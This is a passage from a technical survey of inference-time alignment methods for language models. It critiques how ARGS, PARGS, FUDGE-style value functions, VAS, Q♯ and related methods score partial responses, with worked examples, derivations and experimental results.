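Rashid and colleagues object to the method's basic assumption. They prove in Theorem 1 that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may give any score to a partial one, since the loss never includes partial responses. Suppose the training data label "Your story is promising." as better than "Your story is boring.", and the trained model scores it two points higher, for a loss of 0.13. ARGS also needs scores for the unfinished versions of these texts. The model could score both unfinished texts zero, or score the "boring" one ten points higher, and the loss would still be 0.13.

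The proof writes the score of a prefix as a sum of rewards for its tokens:

r(y₁ … y_i) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_i

Training constrains only the total reward for a complete response. That total can be divided among the tokens in many ways, and each division gives the prefixes different scores.

Their example is a reward model that assigns zero to every token except the last, which receives the whole reward. Every unfinished prefix then scores zero, so step 4 of ARGS adds λ · 0 to all k candidates and leaves the base model's probabilities among them unchanged. Guidance begins only at the last token, after the base model has written the rest of the response. RLHF, by contrast, generally changes the probabilities at every position.

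Guidance can also have an odd effect on the last token. If picking the end token completes the response, guidance multiplies that token's probability by exp(λ · r) and leaves the other candidates' weights unchanged. With a reward of 6 and λ = 1.5, the factor is exp(9), or about 8,100, so the decoder would almost always stop as soon as the end token appeared among the candidates. With a reward of −6, it would almost never stop while it had an alternative. The reward model would therefore control the response's length and hardly affect its content.

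The theorem allows worse cases than a scorer that gives zeros. A reward model could rank every pair of finished responses correctly but rank their prefixes in reverse, and ARGS would then steer towards the responses people like least. Rashid and colleagues rule out such solutions by training the reward model on prefixes too.

### Possible reasons for the gains

Theorem 1 describes what the loss permits but doesn't establish what a trained network will do. In practice, ARGS often raises the reward, including in experiments by its critics. Rashid and colleagues compared it with top-k sampling on 100 prompts per task. They graded the output with a reward model trained on complete responses. Their own method used a different scorer, but the grading model may also have guided ARGS.

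ARGS raised the mean reward of GPT-2 Large's summaries of Reddit posts from −0.11 to 1.57. The gains were smaller for dialogue with Llama 2 7B (from −1.42 to −0.97) and for general instructions with Zephyr 7B (from −0.18 to 0.01), and neither exceeded two standard errors. In English-to-German translation with Gemma 2B, ARGS scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while greedy decoding scored 31.7. That difference is smaller than the reported error.

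It isn't known why ARGS helps at all. The most plausible explanation is that the reward model uses the same weights to score prefixes and finished responses, so it can't give every text a separate, arbitrary score. The two kinds of text share many features, such as a polite refusal or an insult. Preference data also include short responses, and a prefix that ends with a full sentence looks much like one of these, so the reward model may score it sensibly even though the loss doesn't require it to.

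The experimental set-up probably contributes too. At the final step, ARGS adds to each candidate the same reward that is later used to grade the response, so even the all-zero scorer would gain a little from the choice of the best of ten final tokens.

Steering may also interrupt the repetition common in greedy decoding. One greedy sample from LLaMA-7B contains the same question three times, about how many strings of Christmas lights the user wants to connect. ARGS's weaker results against top-k and nucleus sampling in the GPT-4 evaluation fit this explanation. But contrastive search is designed to prevent repetition, and ARGS did almost as well against it as against greedy decoding, so repetition can't explain everything.

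### Whether early scores predict final ones

If reward models generalize to prefixes, the score of a prefix should predict the score of the finished response. Li and colleagues measured this correlation to support their method, which accepts or rejects one segment of text at a time. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) relies on this correlation to justify abandoning weak responses early. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption behind both methods. *InCo-DPO* (2025) later measured the correlation with a newer reward model, ArmoRM.

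| Source | Reward model | Prefix | Responses | Correlation with final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Built on LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B | Various lengths, cut at the ends of segments | Two preference datasets | Strong, and stronger for longer prefixes |
| Qiu and colleagues | The one released with ARGS | One third of a response of up to 192 tokens | One prompt | Barely any |
| Sun and colleagues | Built on Mistral 7B | 256 tokens | 1,000 responses to one prompt | Substantial |
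| *InCo-DPO* | ArmoRM | 100 tokens | Five for each prompt in a dataset | 0.81 |

Li and colleagues argue that where to cut the text matters more than how to compute the score. They end a segment where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, since a language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less confident at the start of a new one. Scores for prefixes cut at these points predicted the final reward better than scores for prefixes of fixed length. They conclude that an ordinary reward model approximates the expected reward, V_ref, at the end of a segment.

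Li and colleagues' own finding that reward-model scores tend to rise as the prefix grows limits that conclusion. Averaged over the base model's responses, V_ref must be the same at every length, because the average of an expected final reward is the average final reward. The scores can therefore match V_ref only up to an amount that depends on length. This is harmless in ARGS, where all candidates at a step are equally long, but it would distort comparisons between prefixes of different lengths.

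Qiu and colleagues applied the same rule for ending segments, with the same uncertainty threshold. Cutting at the end of a segment improved the correlation only slightly, and it remained very weak. In a separate analysis, they scored individual responses sentence by sentence with a newer reward model built on Llama 3. In a response explaining variance, the score dropped by 6.13 points at a sentence that introduced a formula and ended with a colon. It rose by 4.12 points two lines later, when the response began to define the symbols. A text that stops at the colon would be a bad complete answer, so the reward model may have been scoring the prefix as a finished response. This doesn't explain every jump, since in another response the word "Example:" added 3.05 points.

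Sun and colleagues used a prompt that asks how to break into someone's bank account. The first sentence of a response usually determines whether it refuses or starts to help. One refusal scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 at the end, while a harmful response scored −1.88 and −0.50. Sun and colleagues calculate that dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens, but that cut-off is known only in hindsight. Their prefixes were also twice as long as a complete ARGS response, whereas Qiu and colleagues tested prefixes of at most 64 tokens. Early scores could therefore be informative in Sun and colleagues' experiment and nearly useless in Qiu and colleagues' without contradiction.

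The correlation of 0.81 in *InCo-DPO* probably overstates how useful newer reward models are for guidance, though it looks like the strongest evidence for them. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts. If some prompts lead to high rewards whatever the model writes, early and final scores will rise and fall together across prompts. A decoder has to choose between responses to the same prompt, but differences between prompts that account for 81% of the variance in both scores would produce a correlation of 0.81 even if early scores did not help predict which of those responses would end up better. The same doubt applies to the correlations that Li and colleagues measured across whole datasets.

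Rashid and colleagues tested a reward model on 40 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair responding to the same prompt. They left ten pairs complete and cut the rest to a quarter, half or three quarters of their length, with ten pairs at each length. Two people then judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 50% of the pairs cut to a quarter, 43% of those cut to half, 50% of those cut to three quarters, and 80% of the complete pairs. Ten pairs are too few to make any single figure reliable, but agreement was no better than chance at any of the three partial lengths.

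ARGS requires finer distinctions than any of these tests. Separately written responses soon differ in many words, but the candidates at a single ARGS step differ in only one token, and their expected final rewards are often close. The noise in the scores doesn't necessarily shrink when the rewards are closer. When Qiu and colleagues scored two responses after every token, the reward fluctuated rapidly. With λ = 1.5, a random fluctuation of two points changes a token's odds by a factor of 20.

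## Training a value function on the base model's own samples

A developer can train a separate value function to score prefixes, rather than applying a reward model to partial responses that are unlike its training data. The base model writes responses, a reward model scores each finished response, and the value function learns to predict that score from the response's prefixes. Training recipes differ in the responses they use, the target for each prefix, and the loss function.

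A small example shows the differences. Suppose the prefix is "Your story is promising", and the base model completes it four times.

| Completion | Next token | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| "but slow" | but | 0.2 |
| "but far too long" | but | 0.2 |
| "but needs an ending" | but | 0.4 |
| "and a joy to read" | and | 1.0 |

### Regression on the final reward

The simplest recipe gives every prefix the final reward of the response it came from. Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier this way on labelled texts. Mudgal and colleagues adapted the idea to numerical rewards and the base model's own responses, and called the result CD-FUDGE. For each response y, it minimizes

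Loss = ½ · sum over the prefixes of y of (V(prefix) − r(x, y))²

where V is the scorer's prediction. In the example, the same prefix has the targets 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. No prediction fits all four, and the one with the lowest total squared error is their average, 0.45. The same holds for any prefix and any prediction v:

E[(v − r)² | prefix] = (v − V_ref(prefix))² + Var(r | prefix)

The variance of the reward doesn't depend on v, so noisy targets raise the loss but don't move its minimum from V_ref, the expected reward when the base model completes the prefix.

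Averaging also works when the scorer trains on one completion at a time. If the current prediction is 0.5, the four completions give gradients of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5. These differ in sign, but their average is 0.05, the gap between 0.5 and 0.45. Mudgal and colleagues prove in their Lemma C.1 that the gradient from single rollouts equals, on average, the gradient of the squared error against V_ref itself. This result doesn't depend on the condition they use to prove that training converges, which is a condition on the loss that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

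The regression needs completions sampled from the base model. If people or other language models wrote the training responses, it estimates the expected reward when those writers finish the text. It also needs a lot of data, because a long prefix almost never occurs twice. In practice, the network averages rewards across similar prefixes, which it scores with the same weights. A network that memorizes its training set would instead give each prefix the reward of the response it came from.

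### Targets built from the scorer's own predictions

Mudgal and colleagues' second recipe, CD-Q, reduces the noise by using the Bellman identity, which relates the value of a prefix to the values one token later:

V_ref(prefix) = sum over z of π_ref(z | prefix) · V_ref(prefix with z added)

For a finished response, V_ref is the reward. CD-Q computes its target by putting the scorer's current predictions on the right-hand side, and it again uses a squared-error loss. The gradient treats the target as a constant, so training moves the prediction towards the target and not the reverse.

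Suppose the base model continues the example prefix with "but" 60% of the time and "and" 40% of the time, and the scorer currently predicts the averages from the four completions, 0.27 after "but" and 1.0 after "and". The CD-Q target is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.56. Regression on the final reward gave 0.45 because only one of the four samples continued with "and". CD-Q avoids this sampling error by using the exact probabilities, but it relies on the prediction of 1.0, which comes from a single completion. If the true expected reward after "and" is 0.7, the correct value of the prefix is 0.44, and the CD-Q target is further from it than the simple average. CD-Q therefore replaces noise in the rewards with errors in the scorer's own predictions, which can spread from later prefixes to earlier ones.

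The CD-Q target uses the base model's probabilities directly, so the training responses can come from a source other than the base model. But training requires the base model's probability and the scorer's prediction for every possible next token. Mudgal and colleagues based the update on the simplest form of deep Q-networks, an algorithm for learning to play Atari games.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, combine the two kinds of target. Their method, value-augmented sampling (VAS), trains a separate network on the base model's responses with an algorithm called TD(λ). The λ in that name is a mixing parameter unrelated to the guidance weight, so κ stands for it here. The target for a prefix is

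G(prefix) = (1 − κ) · V(next prefix) + κ · G(next prefix)

where the next prefix is the one in the sampled response, and G equals the reward at the end. With κ = 1, the target is the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE. With κ = 0, it is the scorer's prediction one token later. Unlike CD-Q, this target follows only the token that the base model actually sampled.

Han and colleagues argue that keeping the base model fixed makes the value function easier to learn, because its target doesn't change. PPO also trains a value function, but its target changes with every update of the language model, and errors in the value function lead to poor updates. Han and colleagues accept the simplification of a fixed base model because they assume the model needs only a small change, which is also when expected-reward guidance comes closest to the soft-value optimum.

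Han and colleagues tested VAS on summaries by LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model. Averaged over three criteria (faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness), VAS won 75.0% of GPT-4-judged comparisons against the unguided model, 60.1% against PPO and 59.7% against FUDGE. The result against FUDGE provides little evidence about the two training targets, because FUDGE was trained on the dataset's human labels and VAS on the base model's scored responses.

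Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* by training both kinds of scorer on samples from the base model. In dialogue with Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred the guided response to the unguided one 68.5% of the time with VAS and 64.9% with FUDGE. The advantage of VAS shrinks to 3.6 percentage points when both scorers learn from the same source.

### How accurate the scorers are

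Mudgal and colleagues checked their scorers on 1,500 pairs of complete responses from the HH-RLHF training set and 1,500 from the test set. The figures are the share of pairs in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

| Scorer | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

An exact value function would match the reward model here, because a complete response has no remaining tokens to predict. The loss of about eight points is therefore approximation error, even though complete responses should be the easiest to score. Mudgal and colleagues suspect noise in the training data. A mismatch between datasets may also contribute, because the scorers were trained on the base model's replies to Reddit conversations and the check used HH-RLHF dialogues. Overfitting doesn't explain the loss, since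 both scorers do about equally well on the training and test pairs. Mudgal and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, and it doesn't test how well the scorers rank unfinished responses.

The two recipes tie on preferences but differ on length. In another experiment, Mudgal and colleagues rewarded longer responses and compared each scorer's predictions for complete responses with the actual lengths. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, and they suspect this is why CD-FUDGE did worse at choosing between short blocks of text with this reward. A response's length is hard to predict from its first words, so a single sampled length is a very noisy target for an early prefix. That noise can also affect predictions for complete responses, because the scorer uses the same weights for prefixes and complete responses.

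### Prefixes that the base model rarely writes

Even a scorer that is accurate on the base model's responses may fail during guidance, because guidance changes the prefixes it has to score. In the earlier example, the base model chose "promising" 10% of the time, and guidance with λ = 5 raised this to 63%. Suppose a response involves three such choices in a row. The base model makes all three in about one response out of 1,000, so a training set of 1,000 base-model responses would contain about one example of the resulting prefix. The guided model would produce that prefix in about a quarter of its responses.

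This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift. It leaves the scorer with little training data on prefixes that the base model almost never generates. V_ref and the soft value are still defined for these prefixes, and the correct scores don't change, but the scorer's estimates are more likely to be wrong. Guidance makes these errors worse by favouring tokens with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. A larger λ increases both the shift and the effect of each error.

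Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. When they used FUDGE, VAS and ARGS to guide Llama 3.2 3B in summarizing Reddit posts, the rewards for all three methods began to fall once the token-level KL divergence from the base model exceeded about 0.4. However, stronger guidance amplifies every error in the scores, so such errors could cause this decline even without distribution shift.

### Learning the distribution of rewards with Q♯

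Zhou and colleagues designed Q♯ to train the scorer on the prefixes that guidance produces. Its data collection works as follows:

1. Choose a random switching point in the response.
2. Let the guided model, with the current scorer, write the text up to that point.
3. Let the unguided base model write the rest.
4. Score the finished response and record its reward for every prefix from the switching point onwards.
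5. After a batch of such responses, retrain the scorer on all the data so far, and repeat.

Starting each sample with the guided model produces prefixes similar to those the value function will score in use. Finishing it with the base model keeps the training target fixed, because the soft value is an average over the base model's completions. Step 4 leaves out prefixes from before the switching point because the guided model wrote part of the text that follows them, which would usually make the reward higher than if the base model had written all of it.

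Q♯ also has a different target from the earlier recipes. As mentioned earlier, its scorer predicts the whole distribution of final rewards instead of a single value. One version divides the range of rewards into bins and minimizes

Loss = −log p(bin that contains r)

where p is the scorer's predicted probability. The best predictions are the frequencies of the rewards. For the four completions of "Your story is promising", they are 0.50 for a reward of 0.2, 0.25 for 0.4 and 0.25 for 1.0. The soft value is then

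V_soft = (1/λ) · log(0.50 · exp(0.2λ) + 0.25 · exp(0.4λ) + 0.25 · exp(λ))

which is 0.51 for λ = 1 and 0.74 for λ = 5. The mean of the same distribution is 0.45, the value that CD-FUDGE learns from the same completions.

If answers are simply right or wrong, the distribution reduces to the probability q of a correct answer, and the loss becomes the usual one for yes-or-no classification, cross-entropy:

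Loss = −r · log q − (1 − r) · log(1 − q)

Squared error is also minimized at the true probability, but it penalizes an error of a given size equally whether the true probability is near 0 or near 50%. Suppose a scorer predicts a 0.1% chance of success when the true chance is 2%. With λ = 10, this cuts the token's weight by a factor of 19. Squared error penalizes this mistake only as much as predicting 51.9% when the true chance is 50%, while cross-entropy penalizes the first mistake more than 50 times as heavily as the second. Cross-entropy therefore pushes the scorer harder to distinguish small chances of success, which strongly affect the soft value.

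The accuracies given earlier for soft-value guidance, such as the rise from 69.1% to 78.4% for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, were measured on one sampled answer per problem, using Q♯ with λ = 10 and two rounds of training. Zhou and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each problem and took the most common one.

| Model and test | Base model | Expected reward | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 85.8% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
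| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 90.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 34.3% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 57.0% | 59.0% | 60.1% |

Voting reduces the gain from Q♯ for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K from 9.3 points to 2.3. Much of the improvement on single answers therefore seems to come from problems where the base model's most common answer is already correct. On MATH, the gains are slightly larger with voting than without it.

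Zhou and colleagues tested their design choices on problems held out from the training sets. The table gives the accuracy of a single sampled answer. "Distribution" means the loss described above for right-or-wrong rewards.

| Prefixes used from each rollout | Loss | Rounds | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one at the switching point | Distribution | 1 | 80.5% | 64.5% |
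| All from the switching point | Squared error | 1 | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| All from the switching point | Distribution | 1 | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| All from the switching point | Distribution | 2 | 83.5% | 68.5% |

Using every prefix after the switch had the largest effect, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. Prefixes from the same rollout share one reward, so they are far from independent, but they still help. The choice of loss and the second round each added between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Each held-out set contains only about 750 problems, so no single difference of one or two points is reliable, although every change helped on both sets. The final version reached 46.7% on the MATH test problems, which were much harder for the model than the held-out ones, so the effects on the test problems may differ in size.

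The gain from the second round is the table's only evidence on distribution shift, and it is ambiguous because that round added both guided prefixes and more data. A comparison with the same number of extra rollouts sampled entirely from the base model would separate the two effects.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a variant of Q♯ approaches the optimum of the RLHF objective as the number of rounds grows, provided the scorer can represent the true reward distribution. The guarantee is loose for language models because its bound grows with the number of possible next tokens. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound also contains a term that can reach exp(λ), which is about 22,000 when λ = 10. The variant also picks a random token at the switching point, which the practical algorithm does not do.

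### Iterative value refinement

Liu and colleagues address distribution shift with a simpler loop, called iterative value refinement. In the first round, the base model writes four responses to each prompt, and the scorer learns to predict each response's final reward from every prefix, using a squared-error loss as in CD-FUDGE. In the second round, the scorer trains on complete responses written by the guided model with λ = 2. Liu and colleagues argue that four responses per prompt cover more of the possible text than one, and that guided responses are closer to the prefixes an optimal decoder would produce.

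Unlike in Q♯, the target changes between rounds. By the averaging argument, regression on guided responses estimates the expected reward when the *guided* model completes the prefix. This addresses one weakness of V_ref, which assumes that guidance stops after the next token. But it ignores the KL penalty for reaching the better completions, so it doesn't lead to the soft value. In the tree discussed earlier, the left branch gives a reward of 0.1 and the right branch gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05. With λ = 10, a second round of exact training would value the right branch at 0.999, while its soft value is 0.70. With λ = 1, it would value the right branch at 0.125, above the left branch, while its soft value is 0.08, below the left branch. Carleton and colleagues avoid this overestimate in MAVIS by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before each new round.

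The benefit of repetition varied by task. Liu and colleagues measured the mean reward when the scorer chose among short blocks of text in a beam search.

| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Refinement, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Refinement, two rounds | 4.30 | 3.1 |

The second round made little difference to summaries but raised the dialogue reward by about 0.3, more than the gap between any two scorers trained in a single round. A third round brought the dialogue reward only to 3.15. More data alone may not explain the second-round gain, because going from four to five base-model responses per prompt helped only slightly, though a fifth response adds much less data than a new round. GPT-4 preferred the full method's dialogue responses to the unguided model's 77.5% of the time, and Liu and colleagues kept this figure in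 the version they presented at ACL in July 2026.

### Matching the average of the token scores

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, reject the per-prefix regression that CD-FUDGE and iterative refinement share. They object that it gives every prefix of a response the same target, whatever each token contributed, and uses the reward of one observed response where a value function should reflect many possible continuations. Their aggregate value-matching loss constrains only the average prediction over the T prefixes of a response:

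Loss = ((1/T) · sum over the prefixes of y of V(prefix) − r(x, y))²

In principle, averaging resolves the objection. Giving all prefixes of one response the same target doesn't force their predictions to be equal, because other responses share the early prefixes and have different rewards. In the example, the prediction for "Your story is promising" is 0.45, the average reward of the four complete responses, while the predictions for those responses match their own rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. With enough base-model samples, per-prefix regression learns exactly the average over continuations that Hu and colleagues want.

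The aggregate loss, by contrast, doesn't determine the value of an unfinished response. Treat each completion in the example as a single step, so that every response has two prefixes, the shared one and the finished text. A scorer that gives the shared prefix 0 and each finished response twice its reward has an average prediction equal to the reward in all four cases, so its loss is zero. A scorer that gives the shared prefix 10 and subtracts 10 from each of those finished scores also has zero loss. The true values have a higher loss, because for the last completion they are 0.45 and 1.0, which average 0.725 instead of 1.0. Rashid and colleagues found that training reward models only on complete responses also leaves the scores of unfinished ones undetermined.

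The objection is stronger when data are scarce, and Hu and colleagues' training set does not meet the conditions of the averaging argument. It contains about 117,000 prompt-response pairs from two existing datasets. One supplies four responses per prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models, and neither consists of rollouts from the models that Hu and colleagues steered. Per-prefix regression on these data estimates how well sources other than the steered model would finish a text. Their experiment therefore tests a practical shortcut that avoids generating rollouts, not CD-FUDGE as Mudgal and colleagues define it.

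In that setting, the aggregate loss performed better. Hu and colleagues guided two small base models on 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval, then graded the responses with a reward model that was not used to produce the training targets.

| Model and test | Unguided | ARGS | Per-prefix regression | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
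| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

Per-prefix regression still achieved about 85% of the aggregate loss's gain on harmful requests, which suggests that its training signal is not fundamentally wrong. On instructions, it achieved 35% of the gain for Qwen3 and 59% for Llama. The grader and the reward model used to produce the training targets both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so they may share errors.

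Guidance strength may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues found that per-prefix regression gave nearly uniform predictions within a response, while the aggregate loss gave much more varied predictions. A scorer with larger differences between tokens steers more strongly at the same λ, and their default is λ = 1 throughout. Comparing the two losses at equal KL divergence would remove this advantage.

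Nearly uniform predictions may also be correct. For a given prompt, the squared token-to-token changes in V_ref along the base model's responses add up, on average, to the variance of the final reward. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and responses are 256 tokens long, the typical change is 2/√256, or about 0.13 per token. A correct value function should be fairly flat over most of a response and change mainly at the few tokens that affect the outcome.

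To test whether the larger variation was just noise, Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into responses. With Qwen3 scorers and the phrase placed halfway through general-purpose responses, the aggregate scorer rated the inserted tokens 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the response, compared with 1.3 for per-prefix regression. This shows that the aggregate scorer can locate bad tokens, but a value function should predict the final reward. Because the finished response will still contain the phrase, that prediction should stay low after the phrase ends. A scorer whose ratings recover immediately shows a large gap in this test even if it predicts the final reward poorly. A direct test would compare the predictions with the average reward of fresh rollouts from the same prefixes.

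The aggregate scorer comes closer to dividing a response's reward among its tokens than to forecasting it. Its scores along a response add up to T times the reward, whereas a value function's scores are successive estimates of a single number. Such a scorer may still guide decoding well, but that wouldn't follow from the derivation of value-guided decoding.

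## Training token-level scores from human preference pairs

To train a value function on the base model's own responses, a developer must sample and score those responses, then repeat the process for each new base model. Human preference pairs already exist for many tasks, and a developer can train a scorer directly on them without sampling new responses. But annotators compare complete responses, so the developer has to decide what their preferences imply about partial ones.

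### Prefixes that inherit a label

Rashid and colleagues chose the simplest rule in PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), their 2024 remedy for the arbitrary prefix scores that ARGS can receive from an ordinary reward model. If annotators preferred y_w to y_l, PARGS treats the first i tokens of y_w as better than the first i tokens of y_l, for every length i. The loss at each length is

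Loss_i = −E[log σ(r(first i tokens of y_w) − r(first i tokens of y_l))]

with padding for the shorter response. Decoding works as in ARGS, usually with sampling.

The inherited label does no harm when two responses share an opening, although it looks most doubtful there. Suppose an annotator prefers "Your story is promising and a joy to read" to "Your story is promising but slow", and each word is one token. The first four tokens are identical, so the same prefix both wins and loses. Identical texts receive identical scores, so the loss at each of these lengths is 0.69 whatever the model's weights, and its gradient is zero. The shared opening therefore adds computation but has no effect on what the model learns. From the fifth token on, the loss trains the model to score "and" above "but", as it should.

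The label is more harmful when responses differ early for reasons unrelated to their quality. If the preferred response had begun with "The story" instead of "Your story", PARGS would also have taught the model to score "The" above "Your". Only pairs in which the better response begins with "Your" can correct this.

Lemma 2 describes what the score means once such accidents have averaged out. With unlimited preference data and a sufficiently expressive reward model, any two prefixes a and b of responses to the same prompt satisfy

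σ(r(a) − r(b)) = P(a response beginning with a beats one beginning with b)

The gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds of winning. Among the four earlier completions of "Your story is promising", the one beginning with "and" had a reward of 1.0, and the three beginning with "but" averaged 0.27. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, "and" wins 67.5% of the comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.73. The difference in expected reward is also 0.73, because the logistic function is nearly linear when rewards are close.

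The two measures differ when rewards are far apart. In an earlier example, one prefix led to responses with rewards of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and a second always led to a response with a reward of 4, so the second's expected reward was 4 points higher. But in a pairwise comparison, a response with a reward of 6 beats one with a reward of 4 about 88% of the time, while a response with a reward of −6 almost never does. The first prefix therefore wins 44% of the time, and PARGS should score the second only 0.24 higher.

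This example also exposes a gap in the lemma. If we add a third prefix that always leads to a response worth 0, the first prefix beats it half the time, so their scores should be equal. The second beats it 98% of the time, so the second should score 4 points higher than the third. The second must then also score 4 points higher than the first, but their direct comparison implies a difference of only 0.24. No set of three scores fits all three probabilities, however expressive the network. The proof assumes that the model can match every preference probability, but a model that gives each prefix a single score can sometimes only approximate them.

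The probabilities in Lemma 2 also depend on the people or models that wrote the preference data. If the base model would finish a prefix much better or worse than they did, the prefix's PARGS score can be misleading even with unlimited data.

### A ratio of two RLHF policies

Theorem 3 relates PARGS to the RLHF optimum. For each length i, Rashid and colleagues define an optimal policy over texts of that length:

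π_i(text) = π_ref(text) · exp(λ · r(text)) / Z_i

If the prefix has i − 1 tokens, the guided next-token distribution satisfies

π(z | prefix) ∝ π_i(prefix with z added) / π_(i−1)(prefix)

The proof uses the fact that the base model's probability for a next token equals its probability for the prefix plus that token, divided by its probability for the prefix. Dividing every candidate's weight by exp(λ · r(prefix)) then leaves the final probabilities unchanged, because all candidates share that factor and normalization removes it.

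PARGS takes the two parts of the ratio from different policies, one for length i and one for length i − 1. If both came from one policy, the ratio would be that policy's next-token probability, and multiplying the steps together would reproduce the policy. The policy for length i gives the prefix a probability proportional to π_ref(prefix) times the base model's average of exp(λ · r) after one more token. The policy for length i − 1 uses exp(λ · r(prefix)) instead of that average. The two agree when r follows the recursion that defines the soft value, but the PARGS loss doesn't require this, so finished responses aren't guaranteed to follow the RLHF optimum.

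The tree from the discussion of soft values shows how much this can matter. Its left branch always earns 0.1, and its right branch earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. If the base model wrote the training responses, the left branch would win 51.3% of the comparisons, and PARGS would score it 0.053 higher than the right branch, close to the difference of 0.05 in expected reward. With λ = 10, PARGS would choose the left branch 63% of the time, compared with 62% for expected-reward guidance and 0.2% for the RLHF optimum.

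Rashid and colleagues regard the ratio as a necessary trade-off, because computing the exact next-token probabilities of the optimal full-response policy requires summing over exponentially many completions. They add that the policy for one length is not necessarily better than the policy for another. But users read complete responses, so the full-length policy is the natural target, and methods such as Q♯ learn to approximate it without computing the sums. The proof also does not use the PARGS loss, so the same ratio describes ARGS, or a scorer that outputs random numbers. Any advantage of PARGS must therefore come from the quality of its scores.

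### Tests of training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues included PARGS in the experiments described earlier that compared ARGS with top-k sampling. ARGS decodes greedily, so the greedy version of PARGS is the closest comparison. The entries are mean rewards, with standard errors of about 0.1 for instructions and 0.2 to 0.3 for the other tasks.

| Task and base model | Top-k sampling | ARGS | PARGS, greedy | PARGS, sampling |
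|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| Instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With greedy decoding, training on prefixes raised the reward by about 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 for instructions, and made no difference in dialogue. GPT-4's preference for sampled PARGS over ARGS was also strongest for summaries. It preferred PARGS in 73% of summaries, 49% of dialogues (with 11% ties), and 42% of instruction responses (with 23% ties).

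The translation test should suit the inherited label better than any of these tasks. Rashid and colleagues used Gemma 2B as the base model and as the starting point for the reward model. Each training pair consisted of a translation and a human-corrected version, which was labelled the winner. The two versions often match until the first correction, after which only the uncorrected one contains the error.

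| Decoding | BLEU, English to German |
|---|---|
| Greedy, unguided | 31.7 ± 3.6 |
| ARGS | 29.4 ± 3.4 |
| PARGS, greedy | 33.2 ± 3.5 |

On translation, PARGS scores 1.5 points higher than unguided decoding and 3.8 higher than ARGS. This order is what one would expect if training on prefixes repairs the token-level scores, but the evidence is weak because the error on each translation score is about 3.5. A paired test might detect a smaller difference, since all three methods translated the same sentences, but Rashid and colleagues report paired tests only for the other three tasks.

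To limit computation, Rashid and colleagues trained PARGS on a random subset of the possible prefixes from the preference pairs. They also measured how the subset's size affected summaries.

| Prefix pairs, relative to complete pairs | Mean reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1.64 ± 0.22 | 1 hour |
| 1.5 times | 2.32 ± 0.19 | 1.5 hours |
| 2 times | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 2 hours |
| 3 times | 2.23 ± 0.20 | 3 hours |

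The smallest set barely improved on ARGS's 1.57, and the reward stopped rising after 1.5 times. One or two cuts per pair seem to be enough, perhaps because neighbouring prefixes of the same response share most of their words and always have the same label.

### Constraining a prefix to its best extension

In 2025, Rashid and colleagues argued against their own earlier method. Their counterexample needs only three comparisons, which the story example can illustrate:

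- "Your story is short and perfect" beats "Your story is fine".
- "Your story is fine" beats "Your story is short on ideas".
- "Your story is fine" beats "Your story is short on plot".

At the fourth token, "short" wins one of three comparisons. PARGS therefore learns to score it log 2 (0.69) lower than "fine", although the best response begins with "short". Rashid and colleagues conclude that the score depends on how often each kind of ending occurs in the dataset, when it should depend only on preferences between complete responses.

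Some dependence on frequency is reasonable, because the RLHF objective penalizes endings that the base model rarely generates. But PARGS uses the wrong frequencies. Its penalty for following "short" with "and perfect" would be the same even if the base model did so nine times out of ten.

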